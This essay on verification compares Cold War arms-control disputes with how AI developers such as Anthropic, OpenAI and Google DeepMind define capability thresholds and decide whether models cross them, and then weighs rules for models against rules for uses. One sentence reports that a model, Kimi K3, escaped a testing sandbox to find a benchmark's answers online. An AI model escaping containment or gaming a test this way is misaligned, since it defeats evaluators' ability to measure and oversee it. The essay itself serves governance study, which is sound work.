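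Under the treaty, an owner could take a bomber out of its class only by giving it "functionally related observable differences." These were features that an outsider could see and that affected whether the aircraft could do the mission, so new paint did not count. The rule put the burden of proof on the owner, who was best able to meet it.

SALT II had no on-site inspections. Each government relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence systems, and promised not to interfere with the other's systems or deliberately hide things from them. This was workable for silos and submarines, which are large and hard to move quickly unnoticed.

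### A line at 500 kilometers

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, President Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev went further and agreed to eliminate all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The treaty applied regardless of whether a missile had a nuclear warhead or what its owner meant to hit. The Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Washington called nonstrategic, and the Soviet SS-20 both fell within that range, so the two governments could eliminate them without agreeing on their class.

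The two governments still disagreed about the SS-23, a short-range ballistic missile. Soviet generals put its range at 400 kilometers, which would have exempted it from the treaty, but American officials thought it could go farther. Gorbachev gave way, which angered some of his officers, and the treaty listed the SS-23 by name, so it was covered whatever its exact range.

By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors first checked the declared numbers, then watched the missiles being destroyed and made short-notice visits to former bases. The United States also kept inspectors outside a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk had made the SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a similar first stage. The two sides had agreed on how to check a missile's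 class as well as how to define it, so American inspectors could use an imaging machine to confirm that a canister leaving the factory did not contain an SS-20.

These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The ban on the missiles continued, but each government again relied on its own intelligence to check new ones. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile beyond 500 kilometers, and later identified it as the 9M729. Russia said the missile complied with the treaty.

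In November 2018 Dan Coats, then US director of national intelligence, explained the American case against Russia's 9M729 missile. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft at any range, if it was launched from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said that Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometers, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometers. Either test might have looked legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile of a banned range.

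Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow in January 2019 and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometers. American officials did not attend. They would have learned little about the range from the outside of the canister, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as how far it could fly before running out of fuel. To check that, they would have needed to know how much fuel the missile held and how quickly its engine burned it, or to see a full-range flight, since a shorter test shows only that a missile can fly at least that far.

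The United States and Russia both accepted the 500-kilometer line but disagreed about which side of it the missile fell on. NATO governments supported the American finding. Outsiders cannot easily check that finding because much of the evidence is classified, but the United States had more to support its account than Russia gave for its own. Russia also made accusations about American missile-defense launchers in Romania. The treaty's compliance commission could not issue a ruling or order a test. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

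Some evidence of the 9M729's range emerged after the treaty had ended. In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine. A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. If that is right, its range was well over the treaty's limit.

### The 150-kiloton test limit

The United States also had a measurement problem in the dispute over nuclear tests. In 1974 it signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty with the Soviet Union, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Outsiders could not directly observe a test's yield, but they could estimate it from the magnitude of the seismic waves it produced.

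Seismologists need a formula based on explosions of known yield to convert a magnitude into a yield. American scientists had many such explosions to work from in Nevada, but the unusually hot rock there absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The main Soviet test site, Semipalatinsk in what is now Kazakhstan, is on older, colder rock that absorbs less of it. An explosion there therefore produces a larger signal at distant stations than an equally powerful one in Nevada.

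The seismologist John Murphy published a formula for Nevada in 1981. Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine published one in 1992 for Shagan River, the part of Semipalatinsk where the Soviet Union held its largest underground tests. With *m* for the magnitude and *Y* for the yield in kilotons, the formulas are:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*
- Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

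For a test with a magnitude of 6.0, the Nevada formula gives log₁₀ *Y* = (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.57, or about 370 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.07, or about 117 kilotons.

| Formula | Yield implied by magnitude 6.0 | Under the 150-kiloton limit? | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | About 370 kilotons | No | 5.68 |
| Semipalatinsk | About 117 kilotons | Yes | 6.08 |

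The same signal can indicate a gross violation or a test well under the legal limit, depending on which test site's formula an analyst uses. Under the Nevada formula, a Soviet test at exactly 150 kilotons would look like one of about 470 kilotons. Under the Soviet formula, a 150-kiloton test in Nevada would look like one of about 44 kilotons.

Official American estimates had smaller errors because the government corrected for the difference between the sites, but for years the correction was too small. Many seismologists outside government argued that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. In 1984 the Reagan administration nevertheless told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated it. In 1986 the CIA adopted a method that produced lower estimates, but officials who wanted stricter verification still distrusted seismic evidence.

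The original treaty had provided for calibration. Each country was to give the other geological data about its test sites and the yields of two explosions from each distinct testing area. But the exchange was to follow ratification, and the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990. For most of that time, American officials were accusing the Soviet Union of violations on the basis of a measurement that this data would have improved.

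In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at their test sites, first in Nevada on August 17 and then at Semipalatinsk on September 14. The American team lowered a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed and shortened the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the yield. Both governments also recorded the explosions at seismic stations, so they could compare the distant signals with the on-site measurements. Each country also gave the other data on five of its earlier tests.

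The results supported the view that Nevada formulas overestimated Soviet yields, although a single explosion cannot calibrate a whole test site because rock and depth vary from one shot to the next. In 1989, Soviet scientists published data on 96 earlier explosions at Semipalatinsk. A 1990 protocol let each country take measurements at the other's site when a planned test was over 50 kilotons. The Soviet Union carried out its last test that October, seven weeks before the protocol entered into force, so American scientists never used it to measure a Soviet test.

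This dispute ended better than the one over the 9M729, I think mainly because each government was willing to let the other make the measurement.

### Why tactical weapons stayed outside

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union made separate pledges on tactical nuclear weapons instead of negotiating a treaty, because both governments were in a hurry. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, American officials worried that the Soviet Union could lose control of some of its warheads. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced, without consulting the Soviet leadership, that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched tactical weapons from overseas and remove tactical weapons from its ships and submarines. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar pledge on October 5, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, confirmed and extended it in January 1992.

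Bush said he avoided a treaty because negotiations would take too long. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (Potter, Sokov and colleagues, 2000) gives another reason, which is that it was easier to get the US armed forces to support a pledge without verification. Inspectors would have needed more intrusive access than under any earlier agreement, because they would have been counting warheads, many of them small, rather than missiles in silos. Some Soviet officials had been preparing for formal talks and were disappointed that none followed.

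Under the pledges, the United States began dismantling about 2,150 warheads from land-based weapons, including 1,300 artillery shells. By mid-1992 it had withdrawn the weapons covered by Bush's announcement. Sokov writes in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons (TNW)* that the combined American and Russian reductions were the largest ever made in nuclear warheads, exceeding those under any treaty up to that time.

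Nobody outside Russia could confirm how many warheads it had destroyed. Without a treaty, the United States had no right to inspect the work. Yeltsin had promised to eliminate a third of Russia's sea-based tactical warheads and half of its air force's, without saying how many there were. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from 15,000 to 21,700 weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Later Russian updates also gave fractions, not numbers of warheads. Russia had planned to finish by 2000, but in 2002 it moved the date to 2004, blaming a lack of money.

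American and Russian leaders agreed in 1997 to discuss tactical weapons as part of a further strategic arms treaty, but they never concluded one. When the US Senate approved New START in December 2010, it asked the administration to seek talks within a year on the gap between the two countries' tactical stockpiles. The administration raised the subject, but Russia refused to begin talks until the United States removed its nuclear weapons from Europe. Semenov had made a similar demand forty years earlier about American aircraft.

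In 2020 the United States and Russia came closer to an agreement by avoiding the question of which warheads were tactical. They discussed a one-year freeze that would have covered all their nuclear warheads, together with a one-year extension of New START. The Trump administration said that Russia had never before agreed to include tactical warheads in arms control talks.

The freeze failed because the United States wanted a way to verify it and Russia refused. Verification was a hard problem even for governments that trusted each other more. Inspectors need a reliable initial count and a way to tell whether warheads have entered or left storage. Satellites can help to watch a depot, but they cannot count what is inside, and neither country had let the other count its stored warheads. Without monitoring, the freeze would have been another pair of pledges like those of 1991, except that it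 would have capped the total number of warheads instead of promising to cut a share of them.

In February 2021 the Biden administration and Russia extended New START for five years without any limit on tactical weapons. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and check how many warheads it carried. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia formally suspended its participation in the treaty almost three years after they stopped.

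In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not restore inspections. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and no other has replaced it. Strategic weapons now have no binding limits or inspections. Tactical weapons have never had either, though they are covered by the pledges of 1991.

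## How do AI developers set thresholds and decide when one is crossed?

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated how to classify a weapon because each needed the other to accept the classification. An AI developer can classify its model without anyone's agreement, and outsiders who disagree usually do so after the company has decided.

### Claude Opus 4.6, from threat to determination

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic was concerned that if AI systems do the work of AI researchers, capabilities may improve faster than people can assess the risks. A model that can automate AI research may also be an early sign of models that can automate research on weapons. Anthropic's staff wrote this scenario into the company's policy, and its board of directors approves changes to it.

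The version then in force set the threshold at fully automating the job of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic." In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund quote this wording and compare it with its replacement.

Anthropic had automated tests of how well a model works on its own, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they were no longer very informative. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Much of what outsiders know about the survey comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven of the 16 chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)."

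Anthropic then contacted those five. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR had several objections to the survey. Employees would have ticked the same box whether they saw a 1 percent or a 49 percent chance, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would have produced a unanimous "unlikely." Anthropic told employees in the survey's introduction that it would use the results to rule the threshold in or out, and one table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see." Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed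 them hard, but METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

Under Anthropic's current procedure, its experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticize it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, who together make "the ultimate determination." The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models.

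On February 10, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. In the same policy log entry, the company conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to produce an "affirmative case," a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic did not classify Opus 4.6 as having crossed, but it still published a similar document, a report on the model's risk of sabotage, because it had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

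Employees can comment on a draft or anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a member of the board. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review. METR's review was a pilot that Anthropic had agreed to. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't, and it removed nothing from the review.

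METR began the review on March 6 and published it two months later. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, mostly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's original report. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

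### The wording of thresholds

Like the Opus 4.6 threshold, with its junior researcher, most thresholds describe a model by what some person or group could do with it, so developers have to assume who that is and what help they already have. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

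| Threshold | Operative words | Assumed user | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, new biological or chemical weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | A well-resourced team | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical (High) | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | A novice with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
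| OpenAI, cyber (High) | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | None specified | No date given |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None specified | No date given |
| Anthropic, AI research | "double the rate of progress" | Anthropic itself | Progress without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI, AI research (High) | Like giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | OpenAI's researchers | The same researchers in 2024 |

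Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the most carefully specified of these. Its footnotes describe the team the model would be helping as one with, for example, millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programs. The model must provide expertise that the team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19. Outsiders could still disagree about whether a model replaces such a specialist, but the definition makes clear what they are disagreeing about.

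Anthropic's April 2026 version covered models that could "significantly help" such teams make or obtain weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The May revision lowered the damage required but replaced "significantly help" with a more demanding and precise test, so it is hard to tell whether the threshold as a whole became easier or harder to cross. Anthropic said only that the new wording would better track the threat it was concerned about.

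Its threshold for less skilled users, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, still depends on the phrase "significantly help" and gives no baseline. OpenAI's equivalent uses the tools of 2021 as a baseline, but its term "meaningful" is about as vague as "significantly."

For cyberattacks, OpenAI gives two ways a model could remove existing bottlenecks. It could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that attackers could use in practice. The word "existing" is ambiguous because it could refer to the date of the framework or the date of the test. If it refers to the date of the test, OpenAI's next model might remove nothing because a rival's model has already removed the bottleneck.

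Google DeepMind's wording requires evaluators to judge expected harm as well as how much a model helps attackers. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity, so evaluators have to estimate how many attackers there are and what they would do. Developers mostly chose capability thresholds to avoid such estimates.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its older policy listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment," but the February 2026 rewrite removed the references to them. Williams and Freund note that the company gave no reason, and suggest that it may think cyberattacks are unlikely to be catastrophic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz understood that argument but still found it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats. Anthropic does test for hacking ability, but a cyber capability that would oblige OpenAI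 to act under its framework would not cross any threshold under Anthropic's.

The three companies also differ in who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, though none gives an outsider a vote. At OpenAI, a committee of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, which the board of directors can reverse. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal governance bodies and does not put a named officer in charge.

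*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered identifying, analyzing, and reducing risks, and governing that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

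Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified a capability level at which the company would pause development, or included a systematic search for risks nobody had thought of. Some of these standards are high for an industry that, unlike aviation, has no long accident record from which to estimate risk. The grades are also for written policies, so they are weak evidence of whether a company follows its policy or would act well without one. But the gap between 35 and 52 percent is harder to excuse, because at least one competitor had already adopted each of the missing practices.

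### Safeguards without a crossing

A developer that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this in May 2025 because it could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make biological and chemical weapons. It ran an uplift trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests and safety, average scores were 25 percent for participants with only the internet and 63 percent for those who also had Opus 4.

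That is about two and a half times as high, which suggests significant help with planning on paper, but many of the difficulties in making a weapon arise in the laboratory. Anthropic said that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, although it had not determined that the model had done so. It switched on the filters and security measures for that threshold, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

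The uncertainty remained nine months later, when Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite of its policy and described biology as a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most of the quick and easy tests, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough for a strong argument that it was high. Anthropic had supported a large trial in a working laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

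OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. OpenAI treated the system as having High capability in biology, although it said it did not have definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

"Treated as" puts limits on something that worries people without deciding its class, much as the Soviet statement about the Backfire bomber did in 1979. That may be good enough for safety purposes, because a filter blocks the same questions whatever the reason for installing it. The later section on evaluators' stakes discusses the decision rule behind such precaution, which depends on which mistake would be worse.

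One weakness of this approach is that nobody else has to respond when a developer decides a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But being unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold is a weak basis for asking a competitor to spend money, and Anthropic acknowledged that its own uncertainty had weakened its case to others.

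The other is the burden of the safeguards. Anthropic could err on the side of caution with Opus 4 because it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place without undue burden. If the next set of safeguards had meant halting development for a year, being unable to rule out that a model needed them would have been far more disruptive, and the company would have had a strong reason to look for evidence that the model didn't need them.

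### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

This cost was a large part of why Anthropic rebuilt its policy in February 2026. Since 2023, the policy had required certain safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

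Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated," because testing methods could not produce decisive results. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so other companies would not be obliged to follow. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards that the old policy pointed towards, such as a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND had described as "currently not possible."

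The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards, or better ones, for the basic biological threshold. The stronger measures for more advanced models are mostly recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company dropped the implied promise to pause, reasoning that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

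Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay development. If it has, or is about to have, a model over the AI-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If its competitors can all make strong arguments that their models over the threshold are safe, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic says it will often not know enough about other companies to tell whether these promises apply.

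In place of the old commitment, the company now publishes a list of safety goals, which it grades itself on, and a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that it uses only internally. The company must also explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

Williams and Freund argue against the change. Without a promise to pause, they say, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else, while a report concluding that the risk is high but worth taking would not be. Other companies that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now weaken them without adding reports of their own. And if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should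 be pushing harder for regulation.

They also criticize how much still depends on trusting Anthropic. They write that the company will "effectively be grading its own homework," because it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. It has to submit a report to outside review only under narrow conditions.

Anthropic replies in part that the old commitment was never as firm as it looked. Since the second version of the policy, a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund accept this, but add that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct people who believed it. Some of those people now trust the company less.

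The better reply is that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, since doing so could have forced it into very expensive safeguards or a halt. Milder consequences make an honest determination easier. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably, especially because they thought the list of goals and the risk reports made the company more transparent. They also preferred candor about constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

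The threshold mattered to people outside Anthropic because the old consequence of crossing it was severe. If crossing a threshold leads mainly to reports and goals, Anthropic has less reason to misclassify a model, but other people also have less reason to care how it classifies one.

The rewrite also removed the lower of the old policy's two AI-research thresholds, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, along with the requirement to write an affirmative case when a model crossed it. Only two weeks earlier, on February 10, Anthropic had written that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had this ability. A rewrite on this scale must have taken far longer than two weeks, and the new risk reports cover some of the same ground, so there is no need to suspect evasion. But a model that might have crossed the lower threshold in early February was clearly below the remaining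 one at the end of the month, even though it was the same model.

Anthropic has since shown that it can pause without a rule requiring it to. In an April clarification, it added that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. On November 30, 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the pause, Anthropic's chief executive writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back." For now, Anthropic is doing so voluntarily, whereas its old policy had seemed to require it.

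### Doubling the pace of AI progress

The AI-research threshold that Anthropic kept in the rewrite has since needed two more revisions. In February 2026 the company set it at the point where it judges that a model could achieve "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" in one year.

Readers could take this in two ways. It might mean that AI capabilities as a whole were improving twice as fast, or that researchers with the model were twice as productive. These are far apart, as an example in Anthropic's April version helps to show. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and that better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. The combined gain, which Anthropic calls the effective scaleup, is:

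3 × 3 = 9

Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year. Now suppose instead that AI makes researchers twice as productive, and that algorithms therefore improve by two years' worth in one. The supply of computing power still only triples, so the gain is:

3 × (3 × 3) = 27

That is a year and a half of normal progress, not two years. To reach 81 with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to become 27 times as effective in a year, which is three years' worth of improvement. Even a year and a half is a generous estimate, because experiments still take time and computing power, so doubling the researchers' output need not double the pace of discovery.

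Anthropic chose the reading about overall progress, which is much harder to meet. Version 3.1, from April, also dropped the years 2018 to 2024 and added another way to meet the threshold, which is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In July, version 3.4 changed the pace-of-progress criterion again.

| Version | What has to happen | Compared with |
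|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of progress into one | AI progress in 2018–2024 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation, and the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration | The rate it would expect without significant AI help |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, but the trend "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration | That rate and also the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant AI help |

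The July change addressed a question raised in discussion about whether the threshold would be crossed if AI only offset a slowdown in progress from other sources. Progress might then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, yet no faster than before. Under the April wording, this could arguably have crossed the threshold. Anthropic decided that it should not, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a process in which AI improvements lead to further AI improvements. It admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize."

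The reasoning is sensible, but the revision made the threshold harder to meet as the company was getting close to it. The revision took effect on July 8, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later concluded that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Under SALT II, neither government could have reworded a counting rule on its own a week before applying it.

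Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that traces the company's changing statements, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in an unredacted version. The 1.5 percent gap between 1.97 and two is surely smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. It was also unclear how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speedup in 2025, but thought that its models had been key to sustaining the faster pace. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

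Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same evidence differently, concluding from METR's public findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report. Few outsiders could check either view. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

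Anthropic made its determination soon afterwards and published it in the description of risks it had to give investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In a filing on October 26, it stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 2, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

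The policy allows this because Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling. Expectation is a reasonable basis for a safety rule, because by the time a trend shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already done. The company admitted to investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

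The day before that filing, Anthropic had published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going. But together they leave a gap in the procedure. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined in the policy as one that the company concludes has crossed the AI-research threshold. Read literally, this requirement may not yet apply, because Anthropic considers the threshold met but has not concluded that any model has crossed it.

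The other consequences are mostly plans. Anthropic intends to keep comprehensive records of its AI development and have AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees and models. It also plans ambitious security research, and aims to find more weaknesses in its safeguards through internal attacks than paid outsiders do. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed an early version of this last goal, for its biological weapons filters, on October 6. In the November filing, it wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

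## Is danger a property of an AI model or of how it is used?

Anthropic's November 2026 determination was about the company's rate of progress and did not name a model. Rules on AI can apply to models, how people use them, or the companies that build them, and each choice fails to cover some dangers.

### Rules for models

People who favor rules for models think a model's capabilities make it dangerous. On this view, a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous whatever its developer or users intend. The main advantage is that testers can look for the danger before anyone gets hurt.

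In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test, a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so attacking a real, defended one would probably be harder. The testers did not have to know what Moonshot wanted Kimi K3 for, or guess who would use it, to measure what it could do.

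Some dangers also arise without anyone having a bad purpose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August because it had escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, to find a benchmark's answers online. Whoever ran the test presumably just wanted a score. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a tendency to deceive people would probably arise during training, before a model has any users. A rule about uses would address that tendency late, and most users could not detect it.

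Capability can be hard to attribute to a single model, because the same model often does better with more time to think or better software around it. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model that has some. Testing each model alone might find neither dangerous, but someone could use them together.

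### Rules for uses

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against treating danger as a property of models. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, they argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is hours away and ask them to click a link. An honest colleague could send the same words. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

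Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons. Information on pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of what a would-be attacker would ask along the way is ordinary synthetic biology. They therefore want most defenses to be at the point of attack, such as email scanners and website blocklists. They would still test models, but mainly for early warning of what attackers can now do.

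The argument is very strong for emails because so many people have innocent reasons to want them. It is weaker for a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw in software to take control of a computer. Security researchers write exploits too, but refusing to write them would inconvenience far fewer people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of reasoning in a footnote about sexual images. A model has no way to verify that the person depicted has consented, but they think refusing to generate any nudes is worthwhile anyway. So the disagreement is partly about how much legitimate use a restriction would prevent, which varies by capability. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly concludes that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it.

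Some of the essay's factual premises are also out of date. In 2024 the essay could cite its authors' own finding that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. Two years later, a model that anyone could download completed a simulated 32-step attack. In biology, Anthropic's 2025 trial found that participants with Claude Opus 4 wrote far better plans than those with only the internet. These results make the ability itself more worth measuring, but they don't refute the point about context, since a model that is better at finding flaws is also more useful to defenders.

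Engineers in other fields judge safety in context. For example, they assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. Work on the most advanced AI is usually "upstream," covering dangers beyond any one application. The developer of a chatbot has no list of intended uses comparable to a carmaker's list of roads.

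Legislators do not have one either, which makes use-based laws hard to write. A Texas bill from 2025, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

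### Rules for developers

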